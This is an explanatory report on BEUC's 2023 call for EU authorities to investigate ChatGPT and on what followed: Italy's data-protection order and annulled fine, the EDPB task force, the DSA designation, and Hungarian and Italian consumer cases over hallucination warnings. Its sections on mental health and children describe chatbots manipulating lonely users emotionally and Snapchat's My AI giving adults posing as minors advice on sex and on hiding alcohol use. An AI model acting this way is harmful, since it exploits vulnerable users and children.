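# BEUC's 2023 call for EU authorities to investigate ChatGPT

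## What BEUC asked for in spring 2023, and the risks it cited

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels umbrella group that represents national consumer associations in EU politics. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ reported in *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* that BEUC had 46 members in 32 countries in 2023. On 30 March that year, BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The US company OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In April BEUC wrote to two EU-wide networks of authorities, and in June some of its members took the request to their own national authorities. BEUC cannot open an investigation or fine anyone, so it depended on the authorities to act on its request.

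ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the model writes an answer by predicting which word is likely to come next. Answers produced this way can be false, which was the basis for several of BEUC's concerns.

### The laws in play

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, wrote the campaign's most detailed legal analysis, *Ghost in the machine* (2023). Four bodies of EU law are relevant to BEUC's call, three of which were already in force at the time.

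The main instrument in consumer law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). It blacklists practices that are always unfair, bans misleading and aggressive conduct, and has a general clause against conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' economic behaviour. To establish a misleading omission, an authority must show that a business withheld, hid or was unclear about information the average consumer needs for an informed "transactional decision", and that this led, or was likely to lead, that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include buying something, entering a shop and adding an item to an online basket. The Commission's December 2021 guidance, which does not bind the courts, also includes continuing to use a service by scrolling.

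National authorities enforce this law and work together on cross-border cases through the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network. Designated consumer bodies may send the network an "external alert" about a suspected infringement, but the authorities have no duty to act on it. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) records 77 bodies with the right to send alerts and 50 alerts over the two years.

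Product safety law was a less certain basis for an investigation. Under the General Product Safety Directive, which still applied in 2023, producers could sell only products that posed no more than minimal risk to health and safety in normal or foreseeable use. Authorities had traditionally used the directive against physical injury and damage to property. It neither included nor excluded software and did not mention mental health, so the Norwegian Consumer Council called its application to chatbots uncertain. The regulation that replaced it covers software and mentions mental health, but began to apply only in December 2024. The Commission and national safety authorities exchange information on products covered by these rules in the Consumer Safety Network (CSN).

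The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when companies process personal data of people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for doing so, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. People can ask the company to correct or delete the data it holds about them. National data-protection authorities enforce the regulation and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

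The AI Act was still a draft. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Parliament did not agree on its position until 14 June 2023, and the final negotiations were still to come.

### From a press statement to national authorities

The statement of 30 March followed a complaint made the same day by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US civil society group. CAIDP asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate OpenAI. The complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), alleged that GPT-4, the company's newest model, was "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". It added that nobody could prove or replicate the model's outputs and that OpenAI had released it without an independent assessment. It also cited OpenAI's own warnings about dangers that included disinformation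 and the spread of weapons.

Meyer (2023) reported the same day, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, that CAIDP wanted a halt to further commercial deployment until safeguards existed, independent assessments before and after release, and an easier way for people to report incidents. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023) runs to only a few paragraphs, cites no article of law and describes no incident. BEUC referred to the American complaint for details. Ursula Pachl, its deputy director general, asked the authorities for consumer protection, data protection and public safety to start investigating "immediately", because chatbots "might deceive and manipulate people". A press statement like this does not start a procedure or set a deadline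 for a reply.

On 12 April 2023, BEUC wrote to the CSN, asking it to exchange information and investigate the safety risks of chatbots, with particular attention to mental health. BEUC sent a second letter to the CPC network and the Commission's justice department. The Norwegian Consumer Council dates this letter 21 April, and BEUC published it on 24 April as *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems*.

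Only fragments of the second letter appeared in the press. RTÉ quoted its request to investigate the risks "as a matter of urgency", identify where such systems were present in consumer markets, and explore remedies before consumers came to harm. Techzine's *ChatGPT hallucinations* quotes a further phrase about risks of "deception, fraud, mis- and disinformation". The European Commission later summarised BEUC's case in one sentence, saying that consumers know too little about the risks and harms of using these systems. Commission officials wrote that BEUC "called" the network to action on chatbots, whereas that June it "alerted" the network to airlines' carbon-compensation schemes. The wording suggests that the chatbot letter was an ordinary request rather than a formal external alert, though neither would have forced an investigation.

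The campaign widened on 20 June, when consumer groups wrote to their national authorities and the Norwegian Consumer Council released *Ghost in the machine*. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) gives the number of participating countries as 14 in its opening line, but the European Commission gives 13. BEUC's footnote lists 14 organisations, two of them Greek, from 13 countries. It adds that France's UFC-Que Choisir supported the action with an online article, so France is probably the fourteenth country.

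Most of the concrete evidence for the campaign is in the Norwegian report. BEUC was among the contributors to the report, which was written between February and May 2023, so it cannot count as independent confirmation of BEUC's concerns. But it draws together a good deal of outside research and journalism, and its legal chapter plainly sets out where the law might fail.

### Falsehoods, manipulation and advertising

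In its letter to the CPC network, BEUC warned of content that looks true and reliable but is often wrong, which researchers and companies call hallucination. The Norwegian Consumer Council gave the examples of the news site CNET, which had published machine-written articles full of factual errors, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had cited sources that did not exist. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness, or about their rights after a bad purchase, may act on an invented answer. Better models do not necessarily remove the problem, because users who usually get good answers have less reason to doubt a wrong one.

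This risk was the easiest to document because anyone with an account could reproduce it. Applying the law to it is harder. The law firm Osborne Clarke sees the difficulty in the "consumer journey", where an invented answer may mislead someone into a purchase. The UCPD fits the case of a shop whose chatbot misdescribes a product, but it fits poorly when a chatbot gets a history question wrong and nothing is for sale.

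The omission test looks more promising against the chatbot's maker, OpenAI. An authority could ask whether OpenAI told people clearly enough, before they signed up or paid, how unreliable the answers were, and whether fuller information would have changed their decision. OpenAI had a partial defence, because ChatGPT's start screen carried a notice that it might occasionally generate incorrect information. The authority would then have to decide whether "occasionally" was a fair description and whether users took in the notice.

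A separate complaint is that chatbots can manipulate people through human-like speech, even if every answer is accurate. People attribute intentions to fluent language even when they know that a machine produced it. Developers can strengthen this effect with emojis, first-person phrasing and professions of feeling, all of which they could leave out. The Norwegian Consumer Council's main example was Replika, an app that simulates a companion and often a romantic partner. It sends messages that express love, or sadness when the user stays away, and it sells new personalities, "selfies" and a virtual marriage.

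Commercial pressure aimed at a lonely person's known weakness could be an aggressive practice under the UCPD. That argument is fairly straightforward when the user pays. If the company gains only the user's time and attention, an authority has to rely on the Commission's non-binding guidance about scrolling, and the Norwegian Consumer Council accepted that the directive does not clearly cover many such practices. The evidence about ChatGPT was also weaker on this point. OpenAI sold a subscription but no extras like Replika's, and the case against it rested on studies in which simulated dialogue influenced people's feelings and opinions.

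In April 2023, deceptive advertising in chatbots was still mostly a predicted risk. Public chatbots had carried few advertisements, but Microsoft had announced in March that it would place them in the Bing chatbot, and Google announced similar plans in May. A user who takes an answer for neutral information may not notice that someone paid for part of it. Existing law covers this risk, because under the UCPD a business misleads consumers if it does not clearly label advertising, whether in a newspaper or in a chatbot's reply.

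### Mental health and children

The most serious cases BEUC raised in April concerned mental health. One was the death by suicide of a Belgian man, which the Belgian press had reported in late March. He had chatted at length with a chatbot on Chai, an app that OpenAI did not make. The public account came from his widow, through a newspaper, and it cannot establish what part, if any, the conversations played in his death.

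Later official statements made similarly limited claims. When Senator Peter Welch and another US senator pressed Chai, Replika and Character.AI about young users' safety, their announcement described at least two people who had died by suicide "following" extensive chatbot conversations, a word that indicates the order of events but not the cause.

The other case was the distress of Replika's users. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority found that the company was collecting children's data without a legal basis, and Replika then restricted the app. The Norwegian Consumer Council, citing press reports, says the app's companions stopped "remembering" earlier conversations and refused to discuss some subjects, and that people who had treated them as partners were heartbroken. This is decent evidence that users form real attachments to software they know is software. But the immediate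 trigger was a change that followed an authority's intervention, so the episode is also a warning about how regulators and companies fix such products.

Neither case involved ChatGPT, and neither came from a clinical study or an official inquiry into harm. BEUC could reasonably answer that it was asking for an inquiry and did not need to have the results already. The product-safety directive also let authorities take precautions before scientists had established the size of a risk. But it was uncertain whether the directive applied, because the old text did not mention software or mental health, so the most serious harm on BEUC's list had the least certain legal basis.

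The evidence of risks to children was more direct. Snapchat, a social media app with many young users, launched a chatbot called My AI as a premium feature and made it available to everyone within a few months. A researcher who posed as a 13-year-old girl and asked about sex with a 31-year-old received cheerful advice, and a journalist posing as a minor received tips on masking the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Both testers were adults, so the tests showed missing safeguards, not harm to a child. My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, which makes it a closer comparison to ChatGPT than either companion app.

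Authorities could act under two existing laws. Under the UCPD, they judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group when the business could foresee that it would affect that group in particular, and people can count as vulnerable because of their age. The GDPR gives children's data special protection, and the Italian authority had just used the GDPR against Replika.

### Privacy, bias and fraud

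BEUC's legal case was strongest on privacy, and much of the evidence was specifically about OpenAI. The company had trained its models on text from the internet, which inevitably contains facts about identifiable people who never expected them to be used this way. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that the GDPR applies to personal data in the training material, in users' prompts and in the answers. It may also apply to the model itself, because researchers have extracted training data from large language models.

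False statements about people are personal data too. ChatGPT had falsely linked a professor to a sexual harassment scandal and falsely described a mayor as having a prison record. People have a right to have such errors corrected, but OpenAI wrote in its privacy policy that it might be unable to do so because of how its models work. By then, Italy's data-protection authority had restricted ChatGPT.

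BEUC's June statement also cited bias and fraud, but with less legal argument. The clearest examples of bias came from image generators, which sexualised women, especially women of colour, far more often than men. Requests for "African workers" tended to produce images of manual labourers, while requests for "European workers" tended to show people in office jobs. EU anti-discrimination law is the obvious tool, but the Norwegian Consumer Council left it out of its analysis for lack of capacity. The Council suggested that an authority could use consumer law by treating discrimination as a breach of the professional diligence that the UCPD requires. No authority or court had yet tested this approach on generative AI.

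On fraud, a reporter had cloned his own voice and used it to pass his bank's voice check, and Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned that criminals could use language models for several kinds of cybercrime. Criminal law covers the person who runs the scam. It is much harder to build a UCPD case against the company whose model was used to write the scam letter, because that company had no commercial dealings with the victim. An authority would have to argue that the tool itself was unsafe, and it was doubtful whether the old safety directive covered software.

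### Why BEUC would not wait for the AI Act

BEUC's central argument was that the AI Act would take years to pass and take effect, while people were already using chatbots. *Ghost in the machine* estimated that the Act would apply in full in April or May 2026 at the earliest, and only if negotiators agreed by January 2024. BEUC insisted in June that existing laws still "apply to all products and services, be they AI-powered or not". In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *New report* (2023), Finn Myrstad, the council's director of digital policy, likewise said that national authorities should fill the gap with robust enforcement until the new rules arrived.

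Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, told Meyer on the day of the first statement that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against OpenAI while the AI Act was under negotiation. That prediction leaves open whether BEUC was right about the law. BEUC's sentence is sound as a general principle but too confident as a description of the law in 2023. The GDPR plainly applied to OpenAI's use of personal data. The UCPD applied to what companies told and sold to consumers, but there was real doubt about whether it covered practices that only captured their attention. The safety directive might not have covered a chatbot.

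The Norwegian Consumer Council concluded that, because there was no case law on generative AI, the first enforcement cases would have to establish which practices were legal. On that view, even an investigation that ended without a penalty had some use in 2023, because it could have exposed a gap in the old laws while legislators could still change the text of the new one.

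## How the EU's networks of authorities responded

Data-protection authorities used existing law against ChatGPT almost immediately, as BEUC had urged, but the Italian authority, which acted first, already had its own reasons. The CPC network concluded only that generative AI needed further study, and the Consumer Safety Network has no known public reply. The European Commission did not apply its strictest duties for online services to ChatGPT until August 2026.

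### The CPC network

An authority in the CPC network can ask a counterpart abroad to provide information or act against a trader. The European Commission counted 440 such requests in 2022 and 2023, 283 of them for enforcement.

Authorities can also send alerts about practices they suspect of breaking consumer law. Outside bodies sent 50 of the 93 alerts in those two years. Authorities did not have to act on the external alerts, but the Commission says many led to coordinated or national action. It does not give a proportion.

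BEUC's letter of April 2023 was probably not one of these alerts. The Commission's choice of verb suggests this, and so does the letter's title, a "call for action to open an inquiry". When BEUC wrote to the network in June 2026 about the environmental claims of four energy companies, it titled that letter an "external alert". The 2023 letter also asked the authorities to find out what risks chatbots posed and where consumers were using them, whereas an alert normally starts from a suspected infringement by a particular trader. This evidence is not conclusive, since BEUC may have changed how it titles its letters in those three years.

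The network's only known official response is brief. In its July 2024 overview, the Commission summarised BEUC's request and the June campaign by national consumer groups, then reported that the authorities considered generative AI an area requiring "further assessment". The authorities said this in answer to a general question about future market trends, and it appears in the chapter on that subject. The Commission mentioned no investigation of OpenAI, no deadline and no authority in charge of the assessment. Its headings for coordinated action in digital markets cover online marketplaces, social media, travel agencies, payment services and ticket resellers, but not chatbots.

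The overview covers only the period to the end of 2023, and the authorities may have done later or confidential work that it does not mention. Cautious language also does not necessarily mean that they had dropped a subject. When BEUC formally alerted them in November 2023 to Meta's paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram, they likewise answered that the questions called for "further reflections" and closer cooperation with data-protection authorities.

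The network could have examined chatbots in a sweep, a check that authorities in many countries carry out at the same time. It usually runs one large sweep a year, and the one in November 2023 covered influencers. Authorities from 24 countries checked 576 influencers and found that 97% engaged in commercial activity but 80% did not consistently disclose it. They selected 358 for further investigation. It is unclear when the authorities chose this topic, so BEUC's letter may have come too late to affect the choice.

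Influencers were also easier to examine. Their posts were public, and the authorities could check them against the settled rule that traders must disclose advertising. For chatbots, the authorities would first have had to decide what counted as a breach. They could still have taken a modest step, such as comparing the warnings about false answers that different companies showed to new users.

### The Consumer Safety Network

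The Consumer Safety Network is also not publicly known to have opened an investigation in response to BEUC's letter of 12 April. Because the network only exchanges information, any order to withdraw or change a product would have had to come from a national authority.

The law has since become more favourable to BEUC's argument. The General Product Safety Regulation replaced the old directive 20 months after the letter, and its preamble mentions risks to mental health from digitally connected products, especially for children. The regulation also covers software, and its criteria for judging safety include a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", which describes some AI systems.

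An authority might still have to show that a web-based chatbot is a product and not just a service. It would also need evidence that the chatbot was dangerous in normal or foreseeable use. The cases BEUC cited in 2023 suggested that it might be, but did not prove it.

The June campaign also reached the European Parliament. On 3 July 2023, the Italian member Gianantonio Da Re cited the consumer groups' warnings in written question E-002100/2023, *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection* (Da Re, 2023). He asked the Commission how it would set up research to protect consumers, particularly those working in culture and the arts, and how it planned to protect citizens from AI-related threats. He did not ask whether the authorities would investigate ChatGPT, so the Commission could answer both questions in full without responding to BEUC's request.

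### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed the bug and said that some users might also have seen others' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

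On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. The authority announced the order the next day, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Beyond the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. It also said that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, even though its terms excluded children under 13.

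The dates do not support a connection between BEUC and the order, although several of these objections match BEUC's concerns and BEUC published its first statement the same day. BEUC sent its letters to the two networks in April, after the order. Its press statement was only a few paragraphs long and could hardly have led to a legal order with four separate grounds within hours. The Garante also traced the case to a fault that had occurred ten days earlier.

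On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data and let people object to this, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have it deleted. The Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to choose either consent or legitimate interest instead.

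ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, less than a month after the order. The law firm Clyde & Co (2023), in *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond*, listed the changes OpenAI had made by then, including a fuller privacy policy, a form for opting out of training, and a request for new users' dates of birth. OpenAI offered to erase inaccurate information about people but said it could not yet correct such information. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis.

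These changes were real but limited, and OpenAI made some of them for users elsewhere in Europe too. A child could get past the age check by entering a false date of birth, and people could have a false statement about themselves deleted but not corrected. The Garante also wanted a public information campaign with content it had approved, but on 15 May OpenAI placed an interview and notices in Italian newspapers without prior agreement. The authority objected strongly three days later.

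### The European task force

Other data-protection authorities soon followed Italy. On 13 April, the French authority announced that it was investigating five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from a member of parliament (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*). The Spanish authority opened an investigation on its own initiative the same day. The authority in the German state of Hesse said that it shared the Garante's concerns but warned against hasty assessments. It sent OpenAI a questionnaire on 1 June.

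Also in mid-April, the EDPB set up a task force to help the national authorities cooperate and "exchange information on possible enforcement actions". The Garante said it would continue its own inquiry within this framework. BEUC had addressed its March statement to data-protection authorities, among others, so the statement may have influenced the later investigations, but the Italian order and the French complaints are better documented as causes.

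The task force published a report in May 2024 that set out the authorities' preliminary views and made no finding against OpenAI. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might produce incorrect information. The authorities considered such warnings useful for transparency, but not enough to satisfy the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate. They also said OpenAI could not pass its legal responsibilities on to users through its terms of service.

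By then, responsibility for OpenAI had moved to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main or only establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority on cross-border matters, and that authority cooperates with the others. A company without an EU establishment can face a separate case in every country, as OpenAI did in 2023. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024.

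### The Italian fine and the court case

The Garante had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024, less than three weeks before that recognition. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training its models, and had given people too little information. It also made findings about the missing age checks and the 2023 information campaign. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

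OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it adopted it.

The dispute was about what happens when a company gains an EU establishment while a case is under way, which the GDPR does not explicitly address. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before 15 February 2024. It had sent the Irish authority only the files on infringements it considered ongoing.

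The court disagreed, relying mainly on a 2019 EDPB opinion that it treated as an authoritative guide, though not a binding one. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the original authority has already taken a final decision. The court found no legal basis for treating completed infringements differently. It added that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the substance of an infringement just to determine which authority could deal with it. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

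The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of challenge and did not rule on whether the company had broken the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm nevertheless argued in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the ruling amounts in practice to "a defeat on the merits". That is a fair description of the fine, which no longer exists, but it is too strong for the case as a whole, because the Irish authority can still examine the same conduct and the judgment did not annul the Garante's measures of spring 2023. The Garante is not known to have appealed, and it is unclear how far the Irish authority has taken the matter.

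The Cross-Border Data Forum, in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), summed up the results of European enforcement as "one fine, zero survivors". That is accurate for ChatGPT, but the Garante also fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025. The main lasting results of the Italian action against OpenAI are the changes the company made in April 2023 to resume service in Italy.

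### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines. Services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have additional duties, which the European Commission supervises. On 31 August 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

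OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, which covers some of BEUC's concerns from 2023. It must also submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation, and must now publish a repository of the advertisements and include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

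It is less certain how far these duties extend to ordinary conversations. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million EU users OpenAI reported are users of ChatGPT's search function, who are only part of its audience. A chat about loneliness or homework need not involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They are probably right that the search function would be hard to assess without examining the model behind it, but the Commission has not yet settled the question.

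The designation is based on user numbers, as are those of Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day. It is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law, and nothing links it to BEUC's call.

### Was there "no chance" of EU action?

Niko Härting's prediction, as Meyer reported it in March 2023, covered only EU-level regulators and the period when the AI Act was being negotiated. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. No EU-level regulator is known to have issued an order or a penalty against OpenAI in that time, so Härting was right about enforcement.

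His prediction was wrong if "action" includes coordination, because the EDPB set up its task force two weeks later. The prediction did not cover national authorities, to which BEUC had also appealed, and Italy announced its order the day after he spoke.

The AI Act negotiations may not have been the main obstacle. The EDPB cannot fine a company itself, and the CPC network relies on national authorities to enforce consumer law, so EU-level enforcement against OpenAI would have been unlikely in 2023 even without those negotiations. The DSA was the exception, since it gives the Commission direct powers over very large services. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in 2023 that it could apply to ChatGPT once the chatbot could search the web, but the Commission did not designate the service until two years after the AI Act entered into force.

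## Consumer-law cases against chatbots in Hungary and Italy

While the CPC network left generative AI for "further assessment", authorities in Hungary and Italy applied existing consumer law to chatbots. Both examined whether companies had told users clearly enough how unreliable the answers were, which was one of BEUC's main concerns. They closed their cases with commitments, making the companies' promises binding without finding that the companies had broken the law.

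### Microsoft's Bing chat in Hungary

The Hungarian Competition Authority (GVH) opened case VJ/20/2023 against Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on 25 July 2023 over the new version of the Bing search engine. Microsoft had given Bing a chat feature similar to ChatGPT that February.

GVH (2023) suspected that Microsoft had not informed consumers with the professional care they could reasonably expect. The company's rules and user information were long, fragmented and contradictory, and some of the text was available only in English. Hungarian users might therefore misjudge how complete, current and accurate the chatbot's answers were. They might also not understand how Microsoft used their data to train its algorithm, how that data could appear in answers to other people, or how to have it removed.

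GVH had three months to complete the case, with two possible extensions of up to two months each, but it announced the outcome after 22 months, on 30 May 2025. GVH (2025) did not establish whether there was an infringement. It described Microsoft's information as fragmented and sometimes contradictory, but noted that the company had changed its practices after the case began and that consumers had come to understand AI better.

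Microsoft's main commitment was to prepare a dataset of at least 10 billion Hungarian words, use it in its own AI systems and offer it free to other developers. It also promised to provide AI training courses for civil servants, small businesses and consumers, and to publish recordings of them. GVH can fine the company if it does not fully keep these promises.

A separate market study that GVH carried out in 2024 helps explain the choice of a language dataset. It found that global technology companies sold the same products in Hungary as everywhere else. GVH considered AI trained on small languages important for a country's data sovereignty and cultural identity. These are reasonable aims for industrial policy, but they have little to do with whether Bing's users knew how far to trust it.

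The dataset only partly addresses the original concern. More Hungarian text may well make answers in Hungarian more accurate, although GVH gave no measurements to support its prediction that Hungarian applications could improve "by orders of magnitude". Users would still need to know that an answer could be wrong, and more fluent Hungarian could make a false answer more convincing. The dataset also doesn't help users understand what happens to their data. The courses address the concern more directly, but they help only the people who attend them or watch the recordings. The most direct remedy was probably Microsoft's change of practice during the case, but GVH gave no details of it in its announcement.

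### From a missing warning to a consumer's decision

Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM) focused more closely on what users knew. In 2025 it opened cases against the chatbot providers DeepSeek (China), Mistral (France) and Scaleup (Turkey), the company behind Nova AI. It announced the closure of all three cases on 30 April 2026, in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

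AGCM relied on the Italian Consumer Code's rules against unfair and misleading practices. The law firm BDK Advokati, in *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, describes AGCM's reasoning in the opening notices for DeepSeek and Nova AI. AGCM reasoned that a provider omits information users need if it does not clearly tell them that its chatbot can produce false answers. Users may then believe they can fully rely on the answers and make a "transactional decision" on that mistaken basis, by choosing this chatbot over a competitor's. AGCM cited Italian court rulings to show that consumer law also protects people who pay nothing. It added that the omission could affect later decisions too, because people ask chatbots about health, money and law.

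AGCM focused on the choice of a chatbot rather than a later purchase, so it avoided the difficulty of tracing the effect of a particular false answer.

The comparison with competitors is the weakest part of the theory. As DeepSeek argued, no provider has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, so a well-informed user might have chosen the same chatbot anyway. A warning seems more likely to change how much people trust the answers, or whether they ask a chatbot about an illness at all. The later decisions are therefore a more convincing basis for a case, though an authority would find them harder to document. AGCM did not have to prove either effect, because it accepted commitments from all three companies.

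According to the decision by AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that it was common knowledge that AI systems hallucinate. It pointed to a page on the subject in its help centre and to a pop-up with its terms of service. Mistral also claimed that Italian consumer law had not applied to its chatbot, Le Chat, until 29 May 2025, when it began actively promoting the service in Italy. AGCM opened the case five days after that date and later accepted the company's commitments without ruling on these arguments.

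The common-knowledge defence may become stronger as more people use chatbots, and GVH already cited consumers' better understanding as a reason for how it closed the Microsoft case. But people can know that chatbots make mistakes and still have little idea how often, or on which subjects.

The Nova AI case also raised a more conventional consumer issue. Nova AI gives users access to several companies' models, including ChatGPT, through one interface. AGCM alleged that Scaleup gave confusing information about which models were available and did not specify which versions a paid subscription included, so customers could not tell what they would gain by paying. Scaleup agreed to explain that Nova AI only provides access to other chatbots and does not combine or process their answers.

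### What DeepSeek had to change

DeepSeek's web chatbot had been available in Italy since November 2023, free of charge. The company argued that it had already warned users sufficiently. AGCM (2025) disagreed, because the notice under the chat box was vague and appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. The terms of use did mention errors, but users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. DeepSeek's commitments, which AGCM accepted on 16 December 2025, changed the information as follows:

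| Where users see it | Before the case | Under the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Below the chat box | "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English | A permanent notice in Italian that answers may contain inaccuracies and that users should always check them |
| In answers on medical, legal or financial questions | "This response is AI generated, for reference only", in English | A notice in Italian telling users to check the answer's accuracy |
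| On the sign-up page | No warning about hallucinations | The same warning as in the chat, placed before the "Register" button |
| In the terms of use | English text | Italian text for users in Italy, with links from the sign-up page and the chat notice |

The change to the sign-up page matters to the legal theory because people now see the warning before they decide to register. AGCM also considered the new wording clearer, especially because it includes the word "always" and explicitly mentions inaccuracies.

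DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations as well as warn about them. It would filter poor-quality material out of its training data, then train the model on specially written questions and answers and penalise invented responses. The chatbot would also be able to search the web and prioritise authoritative sources. AGCM welcomed this plan but considered the new warnings sufficient without it.

The promise would be difficult to enforce. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out the commitments, contains no numerical target. It also describes several of the technical measures as already in place, so it is hard to tell how much more work the company agreed to do.

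DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and 120 days to report to AGCM. If it fails to comply, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days after repeated breaches. AGCM can also reopen the case if the facts change or the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. A fine might be hard to collect, since DeepSeek has no offices outside China. The company did not respond when AGCM first tried to notify it of the case in April 2025, but it later hired Italian lawyers and attended a hearing.

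The case also led to a disagreement between two Italian authorities. AGCOM, the communications regulator, declined to give AGCM an opinion because it considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine, which would put the matter under the DSA and AGCOM's own supervision. AGCM replied that web search was an optional function. When its officials typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian, Google returned results about a song with that title, while DeepSeek gave a conversational reply. AGCM added that, in any case, the DSA does not displace consumer law. On that reading, the Commission's later designation of ChatGPT as a search engine would not prevent a national consumer case about the chatbot's ordinary conversations.

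### How far a disclaimer protects users

AGCM judged the new notices effective because of their wording, language, visual prominence and links to the terms of use. It cited no test of how users respond to them. DeepSeek must show in its report to the authority that it has installed the notices, but not that people check more answers as a result.

The notices are still an improvement. They cost little and appear where users ask their questions, in the users' own language. An Italian speaker who had never heard of hallucinations would have learned little from the words "for reference only".

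A permanent notice appears below correct and invented answers alike, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart, and regular users may stop noticing it. Advice to check every answer is also hard to follow, because someone who looks everything up elsewhere gains little from asking the chatbot, and many people could not judge a medical or legal answer. The separate notice on sensitive subjects is more useful because it appears where a mistake could do the most harm, but it appears only if the software recognises the subject.

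ChatGPT's 2023 warning that it might "occasionally" be wrong was more explicit than DeepSeek's notice. The Italian authority, AGCM, later accepted terms of service from Mistral that also describe inaccuracies as occasional, together with a plainer notice in the chat window. OpenAI could therefore probably have satisfied AGCM with modest changes to the wording and placement of its warning. Those changes would not have addressed most of BEUC's other concerns, including emotional manipulation and unsuitable advice to children.

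### Did BEUC's call lead to these cases?

Neither authority credited BEUC when it announced its cases. GVH acted five weeks after consumer groups wrote to their national authorities in June 2023, so the campaign may have had some influence. But in its announcement, GVH referred to the American FTC's investigation of OpenAI and not to the European campaign. The Italian cases began about two years after BEUC's letters, which makes a direct connection less likely. In its decision on DeepSeek, AGCM said only that it had acted on information obtained while enforcing the Consumer Code.

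OpenAI was not a party to any of the four cases, even though Nova AI used its technology. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes the Italian commitments as "a concrete benchmark" for warnings about hallucinations. Other companies may well follow that benchmark, but they are not legally bound to. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, notes that the DeepSeek decision places no direct obligations on other providers.

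### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the UCPD. The Commission had reviewed EU consumer law and concluded that the existing directives were still necessary but left gaps online.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the substance of the UCPD. Authorities should therefore still be able to use AGCM's theory. One official aim is to turn the Commission's 2021 guidance into binding rules. If the final text includes the guidance on scrolling, authorities will have a firmer basis for cases against chatbots that profit from users' attention.

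A new Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface, so it should apply to chatbot apps. Authorities would still have to decide whether it covers what a chatbot writes or only the design of the app's interface.

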